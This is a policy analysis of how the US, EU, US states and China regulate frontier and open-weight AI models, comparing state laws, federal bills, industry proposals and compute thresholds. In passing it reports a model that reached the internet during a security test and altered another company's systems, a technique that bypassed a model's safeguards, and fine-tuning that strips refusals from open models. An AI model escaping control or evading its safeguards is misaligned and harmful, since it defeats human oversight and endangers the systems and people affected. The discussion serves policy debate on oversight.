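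Anthropic then tested whether the bypass had exposed anything unusual. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight series, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic is right, the government shut down a monitored model over an ability that people could already get by downloading another model. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter.

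Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other companies could not use them to learn what the government would accept.

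On 26 June OpenAI launched its next release, GPT-5.6, for a small group of partners and said it did so at the government's request. It released the model more widely on 9 July, after Axios reported that the administration had approved the wider release.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and companies that might resist have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a liberal think tank, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which comes from a very different part of the political spectrum, reaches the same conclusion. It calls the arrangement involuntary preapproval and complains that nobody, apparently including the administration,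 knows the requirements.

The administration rejects this description. A White House official says in CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The executive order supports that position on paper. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says mandatory licensing would need authority from Congress that the order does not invoke, and expects courts to block any attempt to impose licensing without that authority.

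That legal point is weaker than it first appears, because the Commerce Department used export powers it already had to shut down Fable 5 and didn't need a licensing law. GPT-5.6 is in some ways better evidence for the critics, since officials influenced the launch itself. But OpenAI agreed to their request, and outsiders can't know what would have happened if it had refused. Two cases within a month show that the government can delay a release and is willing to do so, but they don't show that there is a settled system in which every developer needs permission.

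This pressure works best on hosted models. Anthropic could obey the June order the same evening because both models ran on servers it could control. Under the framework as reported, officials have up to 30 days to examine hosted models, which their developers could still withdraw later, but no reserved time to examine open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The option value of waiting would suggest giving priority to open-weight models instead.

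### Why the framework leaves open models out

The White House has not given a reason for the exclusion, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The newsletter suggests that the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. That would fit National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's remark to reporters in July that the president's vision depends on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", quoted in Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Another official at the briefing did not rule out further action over Chinese open models.

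There is also a practical explanation, which is that the framework depends on cooperation from companies that want good relations with Washington, and Chinese developers have little reason to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models. If it covered only American open models, it could slow them down while leaving their strongest competitors unaffected.

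Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, infers from the exclusion that the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former Biden adviser, thinks the exclusion may unintentionally help Chinese open-source companies. Both views are plausible, since the exclusion helps every open developer, including Chinese ones.

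These reasons justify keeping the burden on American open developers light, but they don't explain why the government would decline to review a powerful American model that its developer was willing to submit. A voluntary review would take some of the developer's time and could reveal dangers before the weights were released.

Officials seem to have recognised this quickly. At the August meeting, they told companies they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a *Wired* report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier capability. That would end the exemption only for open models near the frontier, much as the AI Act does.

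No public document confirms that the change happened. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers. Developers of open-weight models therefore can't be sure whether the government expects to see their next model before they publish it.

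### State laws

In the United States, the states impose the binding duties on frontier developers. Pillsbury describes laws in California and New York that require developers to assess catastrophic risks, publish information about their safety practices and report incidents.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and the developer's later fine-tuning counts towards the total. These developers must publish a report on a new model's intended uses and restrictions before or when they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

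Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they measure and address catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

SB 53 neither exempts open models nor bans their publication. Its definition of release includes letting others modify or copy a model, so the report is due when the weights are published. The law could still restrict some open releases indirectly, because the state could fine a large developer for publishing weights that its own framework promised to withhold as too dangerous. A developer that made no such promise could legally publish the same model if it disclosed its assessment honestly. The law therefore gives developers less reason to be cautious than it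 could, since a vague framework is easier to follow than a strict one.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have blocked an open release whose safeguards were easy to remove. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois also has a frontier law aimed at the largest developers, SB 315.

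In the EU, someone who modifies a downloaded model can become a provider by using a third as much computation as it took to train the original. California's rule applies only if a company uses enough computation of its own to meet the frontier definition. Neither rule covers ordinary fine-tuning, but a moderately large project can fall under the European rule without falling under California's.

### Inkling under each set of rules

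Thinking Machines' model Inkling shows how much depends on where lawmakers draw these lines. It uses 41 billion parameters for each token it processes and trained on 45 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two numbers, and then multiplies the result by six:

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. The model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to predict the next token. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. The formula counts only active parameters because Inkling, like many large models, is a "mixture of experts" that uses only part of its network for any one token.

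The estimate puts Inkling about 11% above the European line and at about a ninth of the line in California and New York.

| Rules | Line | Inkling's position | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Far above | Copyright policy and training summary, plus documentation if the exemption does not apply |
| AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Slightly above | No exemption; notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
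| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Far below | No frontier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Far below | No frontier duties |
| Federal framework, as first reported | Secret hacking test, closed models only | Outside | No review |

An error of 10% in the compute estimate could put Inkling below the European threshold. If Thinking Machines had trained it on 40 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion, the same formula would give 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Act would not presume systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines allow a provider's estimate to be off by as much as 30%, so the true figure could be from about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

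The rule of thumb underestimates training computation because it omits the work a model does to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. It also omits reinforcement learning after the main training and any computation used to generate artificial training data, both of which the guidelines count. Inkling is therefore more likely to be above the threshold than below it, but only the company's own records could confirm which.

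If the line does apply, the tests that Thinking Machines arranged before release already cover some of what Article 55 requires. The Act would also require the company to notify the Commission, document the model, appoint a representative in the EU, and track serious incidents, which is difficult for a developer that cannot see how people use its model.

The rules would be much less of a concern for a company that fine-tunes Inkling. A third of the original computation is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the whole model on another 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would use one fifteen-thousandth of that amount, whether a hospital was training it on medical notes or someone was making it better at attacking hospitals.

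## What do the main American proposals combine?

Most of the American proposals published since June 2026 would have outsiders test a few highly capable models and leave all others alone. None is known to ban open weights as a category. They disagree mainly about who could stop a release: an industry body, a federal agency, a court or, at first, nobody. That choice matters most for open-weight models, because an order to stop a release achieves little once people have copies of the weights.

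The heads of three leading companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, set out their plans within about five weeks of each other that summer. In October the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a bargain over competition law. By early December, members of Congress had put forward the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which has passed.

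| Proposal | What triggers coverage | What comes before release | Who can stop a release | Open weights | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Benchmarks of frontier ability | Up to 30 days of tests, voluntary at first | Nobody at first, later the standards body | Same tests as closed models | Models below the frontier |
| Anthropic | Sufficient capability | Mandatory tests | A federal agency (Amodei) or a court (the company's draft bill) | Same tests as closed models | Less capable models |
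| OpenAI | Large training runs, as in the state laws it would copy | Safety reports, with a larger testing role for CAISI | An international forum that certifies companies and countries | No exemption in those state laws | Smaller training runs |
| Manhattan Institute | A company's request for antitrust protection | Independent risk evaluation | The evaluators | Companies must publish them on a schedule | Everyone who does not ask |
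| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | A public report | The Commerce Secretary, by temporary order | Publishing weights counts as deployment | Smaller training runs |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent tests and federal approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No special rule reported | Other models |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Tests by government evaluators against federal standards | The Commerce Secretary | No special rule reported | Other models |

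### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Hassabis based his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers and is funded by their fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes the equivalent body he proposes for AI. Developers would share each frontier model with it up to 30 days before release, and its experts would test the model for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition for deploying a frontier model in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

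The plan covers frontier models from any country, open or closed. Hassabis expects risks from the large companies' closed models too, but he told Axios that open models that no government controls could pose grave biological and nuclear threats within 18 months. The voluntary stage does little to reduce this danger, because a developer who expects a bad result can publish the weights without taking the tests. Hassabis hopes that companies will want the frontier label because it shows that their model matters, and calls it "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". The label might attract a company looking for American customers, but not one that expects to fail the tests.

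Critics of FINRA say that an organisation funded by brokers tends to serve them. The risk could be greater in AI, because a handful of companies would provide most of an AI body's funding, whereas FINRA collects fees from about 3,000 firms and no single firm pays for much of its budget. The AI companies could favour tests that open-weight competitors find hard to pass. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that industry can contribute to standards, but that government must have the final authority to set and enforce them.

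Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority. It would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would answer to the US government, and industry funding would let it hire leading experts. These arrangements would help, but companies could still leave during the voluntary stage and take their funding with them, so the body would have most reason to avoid annoying them then. A compulsory fee set by law would remove that threat.

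### Anthropic's agency and its draft bill

Amodei wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). In Anthropic's reply to the open-weights letter, he added that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because it would suffer from them too.

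Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Under the plan, a federal agency could block a model as soon as the law took effect.

In October, *Politico* published a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the judge would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

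The draft requires outside evaluation but lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, but it would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe.

A court case is a reasonable protection for the developer of a hosted model, who can keep selling it during the case and withdraw it after losing. For open weights, the design works only if the judge can block publication during the case, because the developer could otherwise make the case pointless by publishing first.

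After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. Hashim criticized the draft severely but thinks its rules on company security, escaped models and automated AI research improve on the FRONTIER Act.

### OpenAI's blueprint and Altman's forum

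OpenAI published a federal blueprint on 3 June, the day after President Trump's executive order on frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists the blueprint's three parts. Congress would write the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, and then stop states from making their own. It would strengthen CAISI as the government's main evaluator of frontier models, including their ability to speed up the development of their successors. The government would also prepare for harm through a strategy covering computing, biodefence and cybersecurity.

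California and New York require reports but let developers publish weights, so a federal law that copied theirs faithfully would do the same. The third part of the blueprint may matter more for open-weight models, because better biodefence and faster software repairs reduce the danger from every published model, including those from developers outside American jurisdiction.

In the *Financial Times*, Altman also proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies, countries and safety standards. Those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Axios compares the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

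The threat of losing access is weaker when a country can download an open-weight model only a few months behind. The forum would therefore have more influence over countries that need the best model or American customers than over countries content with a slightly older model.

### The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour

Leading American AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes granting it on the condition that any company using it publishes capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version has passed an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbour would not cover liability for what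 people do with a published model.

Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies release open models only occasionally and voluntarily, so developers can't plan around the next release. Regular American releases would extend the price competition among hosts to American models. Theirs is the only one of these proposals that would make companies publish weights they might prefer to keep private.

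A company might qualify for such a safe harbour by publishing only a small or old model. The requirement that models be "capable" is meant to prevent this, but whether it does depends heavily on the release schedule. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so an American model published a year after its closed original would probably be worse than the free Chinese alternatives. A six-month schedule would make it more competitive, but would leave less time to learn how people misused the closed version.

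Another difficulty is that a company wanting to keep its models closed might be glad to fail the evaluation, since it could then keep the antitrust protection without publishing anything. But if failing meant losing the protection, the company would have a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The proposal's main safeguard is that a model must pass before its weights are released. That safeguard would be stronger if someone other than the company chose the evaluator, and if a company that failed had to submit a safer version by a fixed date.

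The authors accept that their plan intervenes in the market, but call it "minimally impairing". It would place no duties on companies that didn't ask for protection, so a developer could still publish a dangerous model without any evaluation. The plan would therefore need a separate testing law.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, as Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) records. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Duties increase with the size of the company, whose revenue and spending count over the previous three years:

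- **Every frontier developer** must publish a report on a new model before or when it deploys the model, and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, must also register, follow a published safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

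The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions ensure that the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risk. The bill therefore makes a cost-benefit test the legal standard. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

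Developers can deploy a model unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the Secretary's emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Violations can cost up to $10 million a day.

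The July text does not exempt open weights from its definitions or its reporting duties. Its definition of "deploy" includes letting outsiders copy or modify a model. If a company first hosts a model and later publishes the weights, this may count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new risk assessment and a new report. A new assessment is sensible because the first may have relied on filters that are not included in the download.

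The timing is less suitable, because the report is due before or at the same time as the release. The Commerce Department might therefore first read about a dangerous model on the day its weights came out, when an emergency order could only stop the developer from distributing more copies. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, which would often give the department some warning, but smaller developers don't have to send them.

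The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer would not be responsible for a model that repeats a textbook, but couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a competitor's model that gives the same one. This would stop one careless release from lowering the standard for everyone. However, another clause counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a rival's free download makes such help public. Congress could prevent this by specifying that help from other AI models doesn't count as publicly available.

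### The three bills in December

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though the two are still talking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the revision with the two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The revised FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

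Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It requires federal approval before a company releases an advanced model, and relies on independent verification organisations to test the model. Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that social media shows what happens when Congress lets technology companies regulate themselves.

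The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Maloy says companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Like the strong precautionary principle, this puts the burden of proof on the developer.

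Suppose a company has earned $100 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years. It wants to publish the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the July FRONTIER Act, it would need a safety framework, a yearly audit and a report on the model, but not a licensed verifier. It could publish unless the Secretary objected. Under MONITOR, it would have to wait for approval if the model counted as advanced. Under SAFE, if the model counted as frontier, government evaluators would test it first and the Secretary could refuse. The July text, which has the same compute threshold as California's law, would impose no requirements on Inkling.

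Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three gives open weights special treatment, so much depends on how each bill defines release. SAFE's liability clause, which makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, could matter as much as its tests. Few companies would risk publishing a capable model if the clause covered actions by copies that strangers had altered. But excluding all altered copies might leave victims with nobody to sue except a person they could not find. A middle course would make the original developer liable for alterations that it should have foreseen and tested for.

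SAFE's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, they will match today's best closed models 11 to 14 months before those measures could start, even if Congress passed the bill now. During those months, an emergency order would be the bill's main way to stop a dangerous release.

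### Could officials misuse the power to block?

An official who can stop a dangerous model can also punish a company that has annoyed the president, or help its competitor. The June shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 gave companies reason to worry about this. The Center for American Progress quotes Altman's announcement, in which he called the limited launch "bad news". Hashim reads Anthropic's draft bill as the work of a company that wants protection from a capricious government.

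Approval systems are easier to abuse than emergency orders. Under MONITOR, officials could hold back a company's model by not deciding, and might never have to give a reason. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the release would go ahead if the Secretary did nothing, and the Secretary would have to state the basis for each order, send it to Congress and defend it at a hearing. SAFE's sponsors also promise due process, and Jacobs describes its emergency authority as limited to serious and immediate danger.

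The July text would also have made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have made it harder to repeat the June shutdown, though an administration could have tried to give another reason for acting. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, argues that relying on one department has a drawback. Commerce has little experience of emergencies like these, and the bill does not explain how the department would work with the agencies that respond to cyberattacks.

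The same commentary points out that the bill gives the official in charge of the new system no fixed term or budget. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, and the bill gives the official no power to demand documents. Such a regulator would find it hard to resist political pressure or to investigate a company that withheld information. Congress could reduce both problems with a fixed term, dedicated funding and subpoena power.

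The balance between precaution and permissionless innovation differs for hosted models and open weights, because officials can reverse a mistaken approval only for a hosted model. They can usually correct a wrongful refusal in either case, although a small company may run out of money while it waits. Congress could therefore require approval only for publishing the weights of the most capable models, and use temporary orders for hosted ones. A deadline for each decision, with written reasons and an appeal, would make it harder to use delay against developers.

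### Principles first, rules later

A law can set principles that state a goal, such as "keep catastrophic risk acceptably low", or rules that prescribe specific actions, such as "fine-tune the model on this set of virology problems and withhold the weights if it scores above 50%". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches for frontier AI. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. Principles adapt better to new evidence, but companies are less sure what they require, and enforcing them takes more expertise.

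Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, supervising closely how developers apply them, and urgently building the regulator's expertise. Requirements should probably become more specific over time. They give this advice because the risks are changing and poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve those practices. A detailed rule written too early might make developers run a useless test for years.

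Several American proposals take a similar approach. Hassabis would start with voluntary tests and make them compulsory once they worked. The July FRONTIER Act sets a broad standard and gives officials 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and for the organisations that verify them. Each verifier would propose its own methods when applying for a licence, and could lose the licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. Licensing addresses Bullock's worry about lenient auditors better than self-certification does, because a verifier that sold easy approvals would risk its business.

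Starting with principles works only if somebody can make them more specific later. Anthropic's draft would override state laws but give the Commerce Department no power to set standards, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law that overrides state rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

Open weights weaken the case for starting with principles alone. A supervisor can let the developer of a hosted model try its own interpretation of a principle and correct it if the result is bad, but cannot recall weights that were published because of a bad interpretation. A cautious law could keep principles for most duties and add one specific rule from the start, requiring developers to test frontier models with worst-case fine-tuning before publishing their weights. Regulators could still revise the details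 of the test and the passing score.

### Thresholds that go out of date

The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets a specific compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which officials can raise but not lower. Raising it would prevent the law from covering harmless models as large training runs become common. But more efficient training can also make smaller runs dangerous. If developers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 will take a quarter of that in 2028 and fall outside all of the Act's duties. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends letting officials lower the threshold instead. Letting them move it in both directions would be better still, with advance notice so that smaller developers could prepare.

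An alternative is to regulate companies by their size or spending. An essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that annual spending on AI research or computing would be a better trigger for regulation than the characteristics of any one model, though it still gives some role to rules about models and uses. This approach suits duties that concern a whole company, such as security and internal oversight. It suits open weights less well, because a small company can cheaply distil or fine-tune a powerful model and then publish the result.

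FRONTIER combines both approaches, and *Congress moves at tech pace* praises it for closing a gap in an earlier draft, under which a well-funded company with no revenue had no obligations. The July text closes only part of that gap. A company counts as a large developer only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory that had spent $10 billion but sold nothing would have to report on its models but would not need a safety framework or an audit. If lawmakers changed "both" to "either", those requirements would apply to the laboratory too, but they would have to raise the revenue threshold to avoid covering modest companies that spend little on AI.

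Hassabis would define the frontier by what models can do and update the benchmarks regularly. This comes closest to measuring danger, but a developer may not know until after training whether the law covers a model. Training computation is easier to predict, so a regulator could use it to decide which models need a short test, then use the results to decide which need the full evaluation. For open-weight models, the computation threshold for the short test should be fairly low, because testing them after release would be too late.

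### Should federal review include open models?

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the federal review to cover open models as well as closed ones, and wants Congress to say so when it makes the review mandatory. He opposes a general ban on open models. He attributes their exclusion from the current voluntary framework partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. He thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban but went too far in winning an exemption from safety duties.

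MacCarthy's main argument is that publishing weights is a business decision that doesn't make a model safer. During a security test, a mistake by an outside testing company let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model then altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the new version from tests that the old one would have to take.

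Opponents argue that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI got an altered Chinese open-weight model to answer questions about how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. MacCarthy points out that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning, or get around them by distillation, yet nobody thinks developers should leave safeguards out. This comparison understates the difference, because a closed model's provider can close the account of a customer who does this. Evaluators can answer the objection better by judging the open model after worst-case fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the result is still acceptable, it matters much less that people can remove the refusals.

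The other main objection is to banning models that fail the tests. The journalist Tony Peng argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only people who obey the law. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and other things that criminals still obtain, and that American law can reach the repositories and cloud companies most people depend on. He accepts that it cannot easily reach foreign ones and wants China's cooperation. Even if a ban did not work, hospitals and software companies would still learn from the tests what to prepare for.

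Review also takes money and time, which large companies can spare more easily than start-ups and open-source developers. Limiting review to frontier models would exempt most of them, and public funding for the tests would help the rest. Neither step would help American developers compete with Chinese ones that skipped the review.

MacCarthy would therefore require all models, including foreign ones, to comply with safety rules before they can enter the American market. He thinks the present exemption removes an incentive for China to cooperate. That incentive could influence a company like Moonshot, which publishes weights but also charges for hosted access, but it would have little effect on a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing in the United States.

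## How does China decide which weights may be published?

The Chinese government encourages companies to publish the weights of AI models, although it controls most online services closely. On 16 October 2026 it proposed placing the most powerful models under its export rules, and told companies to register before transferring such technology abroad. Under the proposal, open-source releases would receive licences automatically. It is uncertain whether officials would keep granting them as models become more dangerous.

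### Why Beijing has encouraged open weights

A shortage of computing power is one reason for publishing weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% as much computing power as the United States, which he thought put it two years behind. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) puts the 2025 AI spending of the four biggest American technology firms at $350 billion or more, and that of comparable Chinese firms at under $40 billion. Publishing weights makes up for some of this gap, because developers around the world improve the models at their own expense and other companies' chips can serve many of the users. But these developers don't supply the computing power needed to train the next model.

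Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so switching to another supplier is hard. When a company publishes a model, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it. Liang said that Chinese products were quickly reducing CUDA's advantage, although it still took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and factories could not make enough of them.

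Free models bring China influence abroad. Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries use AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". Adopting a model doesn't guarantee that, though, because the developer doesn't control downloaded copies. A government can alter its copy of Qwen and ignore Chinese standards.

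Within China, open weights also let state bodies such as ministries, banks and the armed forces run a model offline and fine-tune it on classified material. A closed Chinese model would also keep their data in the country, but its supplier could cut them off. This explains why officials want copies of the weights, but not why the weights should be public, since a ministry could ask a company for a private copy.

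Companies have their own motives for publishing or withholding weights. Li Zixuan of Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, said that DeepSeek's success persuaded his company to publish its work. Openness made Zhipu famous and brought in some revenue, and American customers would not otherwise have trusted a Chinese company's hosted service. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sold Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service.

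A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models hardly affects China's security, because few people have the computers to run them at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has the computers, also has stronger models of its own. The argument may be right about rival states, but it is less convincing about criminals, who can rent computers and, judging by AISI's tests, would not need much money.

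### How officials pair development with security

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who took this as a decision to support open weights whatever the risks. Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and the phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 national plan, written before large language models existed. Since 2014 Xi has called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and a Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving the two equal emphasis. Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, so "security" here can cover accidents as well as attacks.

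Officials again paired security with openness in October. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) presents the draft as protecting national security while keeping China committed to "high-level openness". A commerce ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that the aims were to keep AI under human control, keep it out of malicious hands, and encourage open source. This language can justify either approving or blocking a particular model, so officials' actions are better evidence of how they decide.

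Webster points out that China's government could have stopped the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, by law or by other means. It didn't, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because online platforms in China check users' identities and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He finds it more plausible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would change them. He wrote this in August, before an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests, so such attacks may now be closer.

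### Scholars' proposals for tiers

Several Chinese legal scholars want to regulate open models in tiers. In May 2026, at a meeting organised by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three:

- **Basic and general-purpose technology.** Developers would file their models with the regulator and could then publish them.
- **Strategic and frontier technology.** Models would have to undergo a security assessment and would be subject to export controls.
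- **Core technology that affects national security.** Developers would in principle not publish it, or would open it only within a strictly controlled group.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a negative list of models that developers would be barred from publishing. It would include any model whose weights could help someone find weaknesses in computer systems or work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons.

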